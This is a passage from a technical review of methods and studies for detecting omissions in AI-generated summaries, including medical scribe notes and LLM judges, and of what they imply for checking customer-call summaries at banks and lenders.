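The dataset that Zou and colleagues published in 2022 is called OLDS, short for Omission Labels for Dialogue Summarization. It marks each turn of a conversation that a summary missed. The researchers started with five collections of conversations that already had human summaries: chats, everyday dialogues, email threads, meetings and customer service exchanges on Twitter. Six language models of the time summarised the conversations again, and a program labelled the omissions in three steps:

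1. It found the turns whose words best matched the human summary, and those that best matched the machine's.
2. It marked a turn as omitted if it matched only the human summary. It also marked a turn that matched both if the machine's summary lacked a word that the turn and the human summary shared.
3. If several turns had lost the same words, it kept only the first.

In one chat, a woman offered to ask a psychologist friend for advice about someone who seemed depressed. The machine's summary mentioned the friend but not her profession, so the program marked that turn.

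Three people checked 200 summaries from each collection and accepted 95% of the labels on average. Almost 90% of the summaries of the Twitter exchanges had an omission. That figure is a poor guide to current summarisers, because the models tested are old and one missing word could be enough to count as an omission. A more lasting result is that summaries improved considerably when the researchers gave a model the omitted turns and had it revise its work, which shows that the models could use the missing information once it had been located.

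Automatic labels made it possible to cover thousands of summaries. Ramnath and colleagues had annotators apply a detailed classification by hand and stopped at 192 because of the cost.

### Would the missing fact change the diagnosis?

*MED-OMIT* judges a missing fact by its consequences and needs no human summary. Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues (2023), in *MED-OMIT*, applied the method to the part of a medical note that records the patient's own account. An LLM carries out most of the steps:

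1. It lists the facts in a conversation between a doctor and a patient.
2. It checks which facts are missing from the summary. A fact counts as missing even if only part of it has gone, such as "severe" from "severe pain".
3. It uses the full conversation to draw up a list of up to ten possible diagnoses.
4. It rates each fact's importance to those diagnoses as critical, important or other, with penalties of 1, 0.5 and 0.1.
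5. For each diagnosis, it groups the supporting facts that point to the same bodily process, and does the same for the contradicting facts. A fact in a group of *n* gets a uniqueness penalty of 1/*n*.
6. Each missing fact counts at the highest of its penalties, and the summary's score is the total. Lower scores are better.

In one example, GPT-4 summarised a visit by a woman with fatigue. It left out her low haemoglobin (a penalty of 1), her slightly reduced heart function (0.5) and her trip to Vermont (0.1).

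The uniqueness penalty discourages omitting evidence for unlikely diagnoses. Eating lettuce is usually a trivial detail, but if it is the only evidence for a Listeria infection, the penalty for omitting it is a full point. Pain and swelling in the same place both suggest inflammation, so if a summary omits one, a doctor who reads about the other can still suspect inflammation.

On 118 test conversations, GPT-4's summaries omitted 3.7 facts on average, with a total penalty of 2.4, while Llama 2 70B's omitted 9.8, with a penalty of 6.5. GPT-4 also ran the test, which may have favoured its own summaries. For those summaries, neither ROUGE nor BERTScore correlated significantly with the omissions, so a hospital could not have used either as a substitute for the test.

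Three doctors reviewed 330 of the facts. They agreed with GPT-4 80% of the time on whether a fact was missing and 89% of the time on its importance. Both figures may be too high, because the doctors saw GPT-4's answers to some of the questions before giving their own. The paper gives two conflicting accounts of which answers they saw.

#### Would the firm's duty change?

A test on customer records could replace the list of possible diagnoses with a list of the firm's possible duties. It would then check, for each missing fact, whether knowing it would change the firm's duty.

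In the invented call, each of the three remarks that Summary A omits could create a duty by itself, so its penalties would total 3. Summary B omits three routine facts, so its penalties would total 0.3. The two summaries have the same recall.

Checking facts one at a time can go wrong when a customer repeats herself. Suppose she says four times in a call that nobody rings her back. Removing any one of those statements leaves the firm's duty unchanged, so each would look dispensable, and a summary could omit all four. MED-OMIT's uniqueness penalty deals with this because each omitted statement would add at least 1/4 to the penalty, so omitting all four would add at least 1.

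The list should also include duties that only arguably apply, just as MED-OMIT's list includes unlikely diagnoses. It is debatable whether the remark about the heating is a hardship notice in Australia, and leaving it out of the summary treats it as if it were not one before anyone at the lender has considered the question. The model drawing up the list would also need the country, product and channel, which a transcript may not state.

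#### Keeping minor facts from outweighing serious ones

MED-OMIT adds up its penalties, so it penalizes eleven trivial omissions more than one critical omission. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem in GAMUT, a test of how completely AI models answer questions about photographs. For each of its 1,813 questions, models and human annotators sorted the content of a good answer into critical, valuable and context tiers. Each tier gets its own score, and the tiers count for 60%, 30% and 10% of the total, however many facts each contains.

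This would matter for long calls. Suppose a call has 100 routine facts and three consequential ones, and the summary keeps only the routine facts. If each consequential fact had a weight of 10, weighted recall would be 100/130, or 0.77. If the consequential facts were in GAMUT's top tier and the routine ones in its bottom tier, with the unused 30% of the weight shared between them in proportion, the score would be 0.14, and it would be the same with 1,000 routine facts.

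GAMUT also punishes contradictions more than omissions. Within a tier, the score is

(*M* + 0.5*P* − 2*C*) ÷ (*M* + *P* + *S* + 2*C*),

where *M* is the number of facts the answer includes, *P* the number it partly includes, *S* the number it leaves out and *C* the number it contradicts. An answer with two of three critical facts gets 0.67 for that tier if the third is missing and 0 if it contradicts the third. Chen and colleagues want a cautious answer to beat a confidently wrong one. The case is weaker for call summaries. A note that the caller accepted the March fee is worse than a note that does not mention it, but nobody will investigate the fee in either case.

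The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 58.7%. The models had to supply the facts themselves, so the result does not show how much they would leave out when summarising a transcript.

### Detectors that work without a reference summary

To check live summaries, a firm needs a detector that compares each one with its source. The detectors below differ mainly in how they identify what is important.

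#### Words with no counterpart

EmbedKDECheck makes no judgement of importance. Oukelmoun, Semmar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Omissions in LLM-Generated Medical Summaries*, designed it for French hospitals that cannot send records to outside AI services. It runs on an ordinary processor and works as follows:

1. It turns each word of the source and the summary into a point in a mathematical space where words with similar meanings lie close together.
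2. It estimates how densely the summary's points fill each part of that space, a technique called kernel density estimation.
3. It looks up the density at each source word. A word in a nearly empty region has no close counterpart in the summary.
4. It takes the score of the most isolated source word as the summary's omission score, and flags the summary if the score passes a threshold.

If a report says a patient had a hepatectomy (removal of part of the liver) and no infection afterwards, but the summary says only that the patient had surgery, "hepatectomy" and "infection" should stand out.

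The researchers used GPT-4 to write 674 fictitious French medical reports, modelled on 50 anonymised ones, and to summarise each report twice, once from the full text and once with about half of the sentences randomly deleted. EmbedKDECheck caught 88% of the incomplete summaries, and its precision implies a false alarm rate of about 7%. GPT-4, prompted to reason about omissions, caught 99%, but its implied false alarm rate was about 47%.

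The omission of half a report is much easier to detect than the omission of one remark. Karkehabadi and colleagues adapted EmbedKDECheck to English and tested it on meeting summaries with one fact missing. Its AUROC was 0.501, no better than guessing. The adaptation may have worked less well than the original, which used word data from a French hospital. The method also has an obvious weakness for customer calls, because the name of the caller's dog could be as isolated as the word "heating".

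#### Important and missing

CARE (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5-mini to judge whether each source sentence is important and whether the summary covers it. The model answers each question five times, and CARE averages the answers into two scores. It then shows the reviewer the sentences that pass a threshold on both.

CARE chooses the thresholds using documents with known omissions. The aim here is to keep the average share of a document's omissions that the reviewer never sees at or below 15%, with 95% confidence. On five collections of medical texts, CARE found 89% to 92% of the omissions that GPT-5 had labelled with the help of human-written summaries.

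The amount of source text a reviewer would have to read varied greatly. For conversations between doctors and patients, which averaged 52 sentences, CARE displayed about 15. For one hospital's discharge records, it displayed 236 of 359 sentences, or about two-thirds. One reason is that GPT-5 had labelled 61% of the sentences in those records as important and missing from the summaries. The summaries were about a tenth as long as the records, so they could hardly have included all of that information.

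The 15% limit is an average, so like Airbnb's completeness score, it can hide rare losses. If hardship notices were missing from 20 of 1,000 summaries and CARE found every omission except those, the average share missed would be at most 2%, which is within the limit. A lender would need to set a separate limit for hardship notices, using enough examples of them.

In a preliminary study of 75 reviews, CARE's highlights raised the share of omissions that clinicians found themselves from 50.4% to 60.3%. Coverage rose to 79.0%, apparently because it also counts omissions that CARE displayed but clinicians did not find. Reviews took no longer with CARE.

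#### Learning importance from past notes

OmitEHR, the detector that Lin and colleagues built for hospital records, addresses the same two questions as CARE but handles the first by learning from clinicians' summaries. The researchers collected notes from 5,000 hospital stays, totalling 2.9 million sentences, along with the summaries clinicians had written of those stays. GPT-5-mini labelled each sentence in the notes by whether its content appeared in the clinician's summary, and the researchers trained a smaller model to predict those labels.

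For a new stay, the trained model ranks every sentence in the record by how likely a clinician is to include its content. An LLM then checks only the top 100 against the AI summary, and OmitEHR reports those the summary does not cover. Because the number of checks is fixed, a longer record costs little more to check. Checking each summary took 18 to 20 seconds and cost 3 to 13 US cents.

Two clinicians reviewed alerts for 25 stays without knowing which system had produced each one. They saw the ten highest-ranked alerts from OmitEHR and ten from a comparison system that used GPT-5-mini to judge importance.

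| Alerts per summary, out of ten | OmitEHR | Comparison system |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by at least one clinician | 5.64 | 3.32 |
| Confirmed by both clinicians | 2.84 | 0.68 |

OmitEHR clearly did better, but these figures show the proportion of alerts that were useful, not the total number of omissions in a summary. Nobody read the whole records to find what both systems had missed. The ranking also limits what OmitEHR can find, since its top 100 sentences included only 52% of the sentences labelled important. The clinicians saw no decoys, so the study cannot show how readily they would have accepted a false alert.

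The two clinicians agreed on only half of the 141 OmitEHR alerts that at least one of them confirmed. Importance is partly a matter of opinion even among specialists, which is a reason to learn it from thousands of past decisions instead of defining it in one prompt.

A detector trained on past decisions about what to record can also reproduce past neglect. Suppose a bank trained a detector like OmitEHR on old call notes, and its agents had recorded payment dates in 95% of the calls that included them but had recorded missed call-backs in only 10% of the calls that included those. The detector would learn to rank missed call-backs low, possibly too low to reach the coverage check. In that case, it would raise no alert when a summariser left them out.

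The method works better when staff forget only occasionally. If they recorded bereavements 70% of the time, the detector would learn that bereavements usually belong in the note, and could catch a summary that left one out. So before training on old notes, a firm would need to know which kinds of remark its staff had usually recorded. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians' summaries may lack important information, but their reviewers judged only what the detector reported, so the study did not measure how much important information it missed because clinicians had usually left it out.

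### Changing one fact in the source

COVERAGE-TRACE, from Karkehabadi and colleagues, tests whether a summary depends on a particular fact, which someone must first name. The method then changes that fact in the source, keeps the summary the same, and measures how much less likely the summary has become.

For the March fee, it would work like this:

1. Give a language model the transcript and calculate how likely it would be to write the summary, word by word. Average the logarithms of those probabilities to get *ℓ*(*S* | *X*), where *S* is the summary and *X* is the transcript.
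2. Change "March" to "April" in the transcript to make *X′*, and repeat the calculation with the same summary.
3. Take the difference, Δ = *ℓ*(*S* | *X*) − *ℓ*(*S* | *X′*).
4. Repeat with other replacements, such as "May", and average the differences.

Summary B mentions a fee in March, so it should fit the altered transcript less well and give a large Δ. Summary A does not mention the fee, so its Δ should be close to zero. A small Δ therefore suggests an omission.

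The researchers tested this with four open models on their 80 pairs of meeting summaries. The table shows the range of AUROC scores across the models. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Change to the source | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Replace the fact, averaged over up to three replacements | 0.764–0.825 |
| Replace the fact once | 0.713–0.779 |
| Delete the fact | 0.731–0.787 |
| Use a replacement meant for a different fact | 0.533–0.553 |
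| Delete something unrelated | 0.493–0.527 |
| Replace the fact once, after subtracting the effect of rewording it | 0.591–0.624 |

The method responds to the right fact, since unrelated changes had little effect. But rewording a fact without changing its meaning also changed the summary's likelihood. After the researchers subtracted that effect, the method's scores fell to about 0.609, the score achieved by counting how many of the fact's words appeared in the summary. The comparison is slightly uneven because four pairs had no usable rewording.

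This is a serious problem for customer calls, where a good note often rephrases informal remarks. "Customer reports financial difficulty" covers "I can't pay this and heat the house" but shares almost no words with it. The test also limited the models to 3,500 characters of each source, less than a typical NatWest call transcript.

COVERAGE-TRACE can therefore help only when a reviewer already knows which remark to look for. The metrics that Dejl and colleagues developed instead list missing facts. Two of the metrics can shorten the list to the smallest set that would make the text complete. If a note lacked both "she disputes a fee" and "she disputes a fee in March", the list would need only the second, because it implies the first. A reviewer could use such a list to correct the note.

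Dejl and colleagues tested their metrics mainly on texts that contradict each other, where an incomplete answer gives only one side. Leaving out a whole side is a larger omission than leaving out one remark from an hour of conversation.

### How often do AI medical notes omit something?

The most detailed count covers AI scribes, which draft a doctor's notes from a consultation. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. The consultations were British recordings with actors as patients, American encounters from a public dataset, and scenarios the researchers wrote.

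Claude Opus 5 searched each note 12 times and proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which 5,898 seemed important enough to review. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then tried to refute each of these, and a third model settled disagreements, leaving 618 verified errors. At least one verified error appeared in 31.3% of the notes, and 15.4% of the notes had at least one verified omission. The remaining notes with verified errors had only other kinds, such as invented names or physical examinations that never took place.

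Omissions made up 23.1% of the verified errors. Fox and colleagues compare this with four audits by human reviewers, led by Biro, Anderson, Kernberg and Taylor.

| Audit | Notes examined | Omissions found |
|---|---|---|
| Biro | Two scribes, scripted consultations | 54% and 83% of errors |
| Anderson | Five scribes, 14 simulated consultations | 76.3% of errors |
| Kernberg | Notes written by ChatGPT-4 from transcripts | 86.3% of errors |
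| Taylor | 356 notes, each checked by the doctor who used it | 18% of notes |
| Fox and colleagues | Three scribes, 142 consultations | 23.1% of errors, 15.4% of notes |

The first three percentages are the share of errors that were omissions, which can be high even when there are few errors. If 100 notes contained ten omissions and two false statements, 83% of the errors would be omissions, but at most 10% of the notes would contain one. Of the audits in the table, only Taylor's reports the share of notes with an omission. Its result is close to that of Fox and colleagues, who report the same measure.

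Other studies measure the share of sentences omitted. One that Fox and colleagues cite found that 3.45% of the sentences in medical transcripts were missing from AI notes. The share of notes with at least one omission can be higher, because a long conversation gives a summariser many chances to omit something.

#### The effect of the reviewer's instructions

Fox and colleagues also measured how much the count depended on their method. They compared four ways of reviewing 1,295 possible errors in 115 of the notes. The strict instruction told the model to reject a possible error if there was any defensible reason to. The lenient one told it to keep any that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record.

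| Reviewer | Possible errors upheld | Notes with an upheld error | Omissions, as a share of upheld errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% | 33.9% |
| Both, strict, with a third model for disagreements | 10.3% | 27.8% | 23.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% | 28.2% |

A study could therefore report errors in either 28% or 97% of the same notes. Two doctors who checked samples upheld 32 of 33 verified errors, but they also judged all 13 rejected errors in their samples to be genuine. This suggests that the strict method misses real errors, although doctors may tend to accept whatever a study shows them.

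In a strict review, reviewers upheld 24.6% of the possible fabrications but only 6.1% of the possible omissions. To uphold an omission, a reviewer has to decide whether the missing fact belonged in the note.

Another check of 40 rejected omissions found that 65% were rejected because the fact was immaterial or not required in that kind of note, and 25% because it appeared elsewhere in the note. MED-OMIT would probably have counted some of that 25% as omissions, because it examines only one section. In a customer record, a complaint that appears in the free text but not in the complaint field would count as present if the whole record were checked, but absent if only the complaint field were.

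A strict reviewer could also reject the remarks that a lender most needs to check, such as the invented caller's remark about heating, which one could reasonably argue is not a hardship notice. Fox and colleagues' method suits a researcher who wants a count that is hard to dispute. A lender looking for possible hardship notices would do better with a more lenient instruction, even though staff would have more false alarms to read.

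The scribes also differed from one another. In 22 consultations, one product left out a diagnosis that the doctor had stated aloud, and the other two products had no errors in that group. The first product did this with both note templates the researchers tried, so the likely cause is its note format. A call summariser with no place for complaints could omit them just as consistently, which would be easier to fix than random omissions.

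### What carries over to customer calls?

The closest public evidence on customer contacts does not measure duties. The labels for the Twitter exchanges in OLDS depend on what people chose to include in their summaries, Mayilvaghanan and colleagues measured broad categories of content, and Airbnb's graders looked for what the next agent would need.

The methods from medicine should transfer better than the results. A firm can list the facts in a call, decide which matter, and check whether the summary includes them. It can also expect its omission rate to depend heavily on the reviewer's instructions, since that problem isn't specific to medicine.

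Deciding what matters may be easier in finance than in medicine. In one study cited by Fox and colleagues, ten clinicians agreed only fairly well on whether documentation errors were genuine. A firm's duties come from written rules, so trained reviewers may agree more often on clear cases, such as a customer who says she wants to complain. They would probably still disagree about remarks like the one about heating.

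The medical results may also understate the risk of omission in summaries of customer calls. Doctors ask about allergies and medicines, and their notes usually have a place for the answers. The invented caller raised the missed call-backs, the bereavement and the fee without being asked. Medical notes also tend to repeat important facts, which gives a reader a second chance to find them, while a customer may mention a disputed fee only once.

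A bank also cannot use the medical omission rate as a target. Most consultations contain something that the note must record, but many customer calls contain no complaint, hardship notice or dispute. If 5% of calls contained consequential content, a summariser that omitted all of it would have a consequential omission in only 5% of its summaries. That is a third of the rate Fox and colleagues found for medical scribes, so the useful figure for a bank is the share of consequential remarks that its summaries omit.

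## Can another AI model catch the omission?

Another AI model can catch some omissions, mainly when it lists the facts in the source and then checks the summary for each one. In the most detailed test so far, which used medical notes, the best method flagged just over a third of the notes with an omission and about 6% of the sound ones. If omissions are rare, a checker with those rates will flag far more sound summaries than faulty ones.

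### Why a judge finds it hard

A firm that cannot afford to have people check every summary can give each summary and its source to an LLM judge. The judge returns a verdict or a score, and staff review the summaries that fail.

An omission leaves no text to inspect, so a judge model asked "Is anything missing?" has to work out what the summary should contain and then check whether any of it is missing.

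### AbsenceBench

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler version of this task. Models received a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and had to list the missing lines. The 4,302 documents were poems, number sequences and proposed software changes on GitHub. Answers were scored by F1, so models lost marks both for deleted lines they failed to list and for lines they listed wrongly.

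The best of 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2%, and none scored above 40% on the software changes. For comparison, the researchers inserted lines from a Harry Potter dataset into the documents and asked three of the models to find them. The table gives F1 scores on the poems as percentages.

| Model | Lines inserted | Lines deleted | Lines deleted, with a marker in each gap |
|---|---|---|---|
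| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 99.5 | 73.5 | 87.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | About 99.5 | 30.2 | 50.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | About 99.5 | 32.8 | 60.7 |

The researchers suggest that models miss deletions because of attention, the mechanism by which an LLM weighs the other parts of a text as it processes each word, since a deleted line leaves nothing to weigh. Scores rose when a marker reading "missing line" filled each gap, but the marker also showed the model where to look, which would help whatever the cause. The comparison with insertions may also exaggerate how much harder deletions are to detect, because a line from Harry Potter looks out of place in a poem even without the original beside it.

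Models did worse when fewer lines were missing, so a firm may struggle to use them to find a single omitted remark. Extra reasoning raised scores a little, from 63.6% to 71.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 66.9% to 69.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

These models are old, and the benchmark's own leaderboard, AbsenceBench's *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still shows only the original 14. A results-tracking page, Wizwand's *Omission Detection on AbsenceBench (val)*, lists a later result from May 2026, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a pipeline that used code, scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on numbers, but only 44.7% on software changes. As Fu and colleagues point out, a simple program can compare two documents line by line. This method doesn't work for a call summary because the summary rephrases what the customer said.

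### Judging medical notes

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, from August 2026, tests judges on this harder task, with a transcript and a rephrased note. The researchers work at Composo, which builds AI evaluation tools, and some of them also carried out the census of AI scribes. They made 500 pairs of notes, each with a sound note and a copy containing one planted error. In 298 copies they removed a fact established in the consultation, and in 202 they added or altered something.

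The main measure, paired discrimination, is how often a judge scores the flawed note lower than the sound one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5. For example, one judge scored the note with the omission lower in 27% of pairs and gave both notes the same score in 63%, so its result was 0.27 + 0.63/2, or about 0.585.

Eight simple judges covered every combination of three choices: whether they checked only that the transcript supported the note or also that the note was complete, whether they answered yes or no or gave a score out of ten, and whether they were asked once or eight times. Their paired discrimination was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

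A firm has no intact copy of the note to compare with, so it needs to know how often a judge flags a note when shown it alone. The table gives results for four of the eight judges.

| What the judge checked and how | Paired, added or altered | Paired, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Sound notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only, yes or no, once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
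| Support and completeness, yes or no, once | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness, yes or no, eight times | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness, score, eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The judges that flagged the most omissions also flagged nearly a third of the sound notes. The others flagged notes with omissions hardly more often than sound ones.

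People may not have this particular weakness. The physicians mentioned earlier, who missed most planted omissions, caught planted errors at about the same rate.

### Remedies that did not work

The choices in the table were attempts to help the judge catch omissions. Adding completeness to its instructions raised paired discrimination on omissions by 0.05 on average, as did asking for a score instead of yes or no. Asking the judge eight times raised it by less. These changes mostly affected how readily the judge flagged any note, whether or not the note was sound.

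The researchers also tried changing the instructions of a judge that Composo uses commercially, which state that "Omissions are NOT errors". Deleting the passages that excluded omissions lowered detection from 16.4% to 13.1%. Adding an instruction to report clinically significant omissions raised it to 25.6%. All three versions flagged 12.1% of sound notes, above the 10% that the researchers set as the limit for practical use. A firm that buys a ready-made faithfulness judge could unknowingly be using one with the same exclusion.

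Finally, the researchers used GEPA, a program that tests a prompt on examples, reviews the mistakes and rewrites the prompt. In their main search, the best new prompt for checking individual facts scored 5.2 points higher than the original in paired discrimination on the consultations used to select it, but 2.3 points lower on new ones. A rewritten prompt for a judge that gave one overall score gained almost nothing.

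An earlier search had produced a prompt that told the judge to list the transcript's facts and check each one. With that prompt, the judge flagged 23.0% of notes with omissions and 21.9% of sound ones, so it was useless for telling them apart. But during the search, the judge had no reasoning allowance and a limit of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer, which was too little room to follow the instructions properly. The same prompt worked much better when the judge had more room.

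### Listing the facts and checking each one

Under this approach, the list for the invented call would contain "nobody rang her back, for the third time", and the judge would check whether Summary A includes that specific statement.

The researchers tested two versions. One is a pipeline of several model calls:

1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript, about 39 per consultation, without seeing the note.
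2. Another model removes duplicates and poorly supported facts, and grades the rest by severity.
3. A judge decides whether the note contains each fact fully, partly or not at all. A further check looks again at any fact it marked absent.
4. The system flags the note if a critical fact is absent.

The other version is the prompt from the earlier search, run with a large reasoning allowance. It does the listing and checking in one call and returns a score out of ten. The researchers ran it three times on each note and flagged the note if at least two runs scored it below ten.

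| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% (72 of 293) | 36.9% (108 of 293) |
| Sound notes wrongly flagged | 2.7% (3 of 112) | 6.2% (7 of 112) |
| Notes with a critical omission flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Paired discrimination, omissions | 0.795 | 0.670 |
| Paired discrimination, added or altered content | 0.661 | 0.978 |
| What the reviewer receives | The missing fact, its severity and a quotation | A score |
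| Reported cost per note | 45 US cents | 4.6 US cents |

The single prompt finds more omissions, but its alert shows only that something may be wrong, while the pipeline's alert shows the reviewer what to look for. The pipeline is poor at catching false statements because a summary can include an invented fact without leaving out a real one. A firm would therefore also need a faithfulness check.

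The price gap may be smaller than it looks. The paper describes the 4.6 cents as the cost of one call, but the 36.9% figure depends on three calls. If the 4.6 cents does not cover the other two, the full method costs about 14 cents.

#### Why separate verdicts matter

The pipeline would have caught far fewer notes with omissions if it had averaged its verdicts. One missing fact among about 38 barely changes the average, so notes with an omission still contained 92.9% of the listed facts on average, compared with 95.3% for sound notes. In a test on 47 of the consultations, a threshold on the average caught 7.6% of the notes with omissions at a false alarm rate of 2.1%. Using the same verdicts, flagging any note with a critical fact marked absent caught 20.6% at the same false alarm rate.

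Giving an ordinary judge the list of facts raised paired discrimination on omissions only from 0.570 to 0.634 when the judge still gave one overall score. Discrimination reached 0.786 with a separate verdict on each fact.

### More reasoning and a different model

Allowing more reasoning raised a plain judge's paired discrimination on omissions from 0.570 to 0.670, but a judge with a carefully written omission prompt improved only from 0.635 to 0.649. A judge that had both the fact list and extra reasoning but gave one overall score reached 0.699, below the 0.786 from separate verdicts. Extra reasoning also made judges better at finding added or altered content, so the gap between the two kinds of error remained.

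Most of these results come from one family of OpenAI's GPT models. With a Google Gemini model, two of the simple judges scored 0.95 and 0.96 on added or altered content, and 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions. They still did worse on omissions, but the better of the two was useful on single notes. When prompted once for a score, it flagged 19.9% of notes with omissions and 2.1% of sound notes. With the same prompt, the GPT model flagged 4.7% and 5.7%, respectively.

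When the researchers instead counted any score below a perfect ten as a flag, this plain Gemini judge caught 44.9% of the notes with omissions, with a false alarm rate of 9.6%. It caught more than the single prompt did but raised more false alarms. The researchers warn that this threshold may not work on other notes. The result still weakens the case for always listing facts first, because a newer or different model may do fairly well with a plain question. The Gemini model could not run without some reasoning, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the model from the effect of reasoning.

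The pipeline still did slightly better than the plain judge when both used Gemini. On the same 47 consultations, it caught 22.1% of the notes with omissions, compared with 16.5% for the plain judge, and both had a false alarm rate of 2.1%. The single prompt also worked with Gemini, catching 34.4% of the notes with omissions at a false alarm rate of 6.4%.

### Results on real notes

The researchers then ran three judges on 261 notes that commercial scribes had produced for the census. Reviewing models had verified an omission in 87 of the notes and found no error in the other 174.

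| Judge, with its original threshold | Notes with a verified omission flagged | Notes with no known error flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight simple judges | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Pipeline | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt, run once | 85.1% | 44.2% |

Both rates rose for every judge. Real notes leave out more facts. The pipeline marked 2.0 facts absent per real note, compared with 1.1 in the planted test. Some of the apparent false alarms may therefore be genuine omissions that the census missed.

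With a stricter threshold that flagged only scores below eight, the single prompt caught 32.2% at a false alarm rate of 5.2%. But the researchers chose that threshold on the same notes, so it may do worse on new ones. At the original threshold, the prompt's false alarm rate ranged from 30% to 71% across the three scribes, so a firm that changed its summariser would need to reset the threshold. The researchers did not reset the pipeline's rule, and its false alarm rate of 22.4% is too high for most uses.

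The pipeline flagged 45 notes that had verified omissions. For 34 of them, a fact in the alert matched the verified omission, according to an automatic comparison of the wording.

### When the fact survives elsewhere in the note

In 57 of the 293 notes with omissions, the researchers removed the main statement of a fact but left a full restatement elsewhere. The pipeline flagged none of these notes, and the single prompt flagged four.

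The note still contained the information, so the judges were arguably right. But in 55 of the 61 such pairs in the full set, the surviving mention was under a different heading. For example, an examination finding might be missing from the examination section and appear only in the doctor's assessment.

A customer record fails in the same way if it mentions the missed call-backs in free text but leaves the complaint field empty. The researchers propose checking each section separately but have not tested this. For a customer record, that would mean comparing the complaint field alone with the call.

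### What these rates would mean for 10,000 summaries

Suppose a firm produces 10,000 summaries and 100 of them have a consequential omission. The table applies the rates from the planted medical errors. It is only an illustration, because nobody has measured these rates on customer calls.

| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions found | 100 × 0.246 ≈ 25 | 100 × 0.369 ≈ 37 |
| Omissions missed | 75 | 63 |
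| False alarms | 9,900 × 0.027 ≈ 267 | 9,900 × 0.062 ≈ 614 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | About 1 in 12 | About 1 in 18 |

With the single prompt, staff would review 651 summaries to find 37 omissions. If each review took five minutes, that would be 54 hours of work, or about an hour and a half per omission found. Reviewing 651 summaries at random would find only six or seven omissions, even if the reviewers missed nothing. However, passing the judge only slightly lowers the chance that a summary has a consequential omission, from 1% to about 0.7%.

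The number of false alarms is uncertain because the rate comes from only seven flags among 112 sound notes. The study's 95% interval of 3.1% to 12.3% would mean about 300 to 1,200 false alarms. The share of alerts that are correct also depends heavily on how common omissions are. If 1,000 of the 10,000 summaries had an omission, the single prompt would find 369 of them and raise 558 false alarms, so about two in five alerts would be correct.

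### How far to trust the results

The researchers designed the pipeline themselves and have a commercial interest in showing that evaluation needs specialised tools. They disclose this, and have published their prompts, test pairs and judgements on those pairs. They also report that their commercial judge did badly and that neither of their better methods comes close to solving the problem.

They state several other limits:

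- No outside clinician has labelled the omissions in the test. A physician reviewed ten of the 35 notes on which the pipeline and the best simple judge disagreed in one test, and sided with the pipeline on all ten, but the physician was one of the authors.
- They settled the flagging rules for both successful methods after seeing some of the results.
- Each flawed note had one planted error, while real notes often have several.
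- The pipeline resembles the way the researchers built the test, which may favour it. A cruder fact-listing method with different prompts had similar paired discrimination, so the resemblance probably does not explain the whole gain.

#### Other studies of LLM judges

*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study by Johns Hopkins University researchers, tested how well three models could judge whether chatbot answers to patients' questions were complete. The results were even less encouraging, with AUROC scores between 0.49 and 0.66, where guessing gives 0.5. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to review at least 90% of all answers. Giving the models worked examples made them flag more answers but did not make them better at telling complete answers from incomplete ones.

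Even when an AI judge and a clinician both found an answer incomplete, they named the same omission only about a quarter of the time. A firm that counted only matching verdicts would overestimate the judge's ability to identify what was missing. But judging these answers is harder than checking a summary, because the judge has no transcript and has to determine what a good answer would contain.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, found the same imbalance outside medicine. Models reviewing answer keys with planted mistakes caught wrongly added items six to seven times as often as missing ones. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* also cites a study led by Alexandra Dahlberg in which, across three languages, a clinical judge reacted about half as strongly to deletions as to changes.

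The same paper cites one study as contrary evidence. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (Hussain, 2026) reports that leading LLM judges were only 52% accurate on mental health counselling data, and that some methods found almost no hallucinations. The Composo researchers attribute the difference to the task and the measure. Hussain's own method, which trains conventional models on features designed with experts, detected hallucinations better (F1 scores of 0.72 and 0.85) than omissions (0.59 to 0.64).

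AI models can label omissions fairly well when they have a human-written summary as a guide. Bedi and colleagues' study of CARE, the detector that highlights missing source sentences, compared GPT-5's labels with clinicians' labels on doctor-patient conversations. GPT-5 agreed with the clinicians at an F1 score of 0.66, close to the 0.72 between two clinicians. This suggests that much of the difficulty of catching omissions is deciding what the summary should have included.

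### Would a short fixed list be easier?

A bank could ask another model to check a call only for complaints, hardship notices, disputes and vulnerability disclosures, since it does not need to recover every fact. This should be easier than listing 38 facts and grading each one, and several results indirectly support the idea.

Chen and colleagues gave models a list of 15 words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". The largest model scored 0.77 when it judged words one at a time and 0.48 when it had to list all the words that fit the rule. When GPT-5.1 could reason first, the gap between the two tasks almost disappeared. Karkehabadi and colleagues tested small models on meeting summaries. Asking a model eight times whether anything was missing gave an AUROC of 0.552, while checking for a named fact gave a modest improvement, to 0.622.

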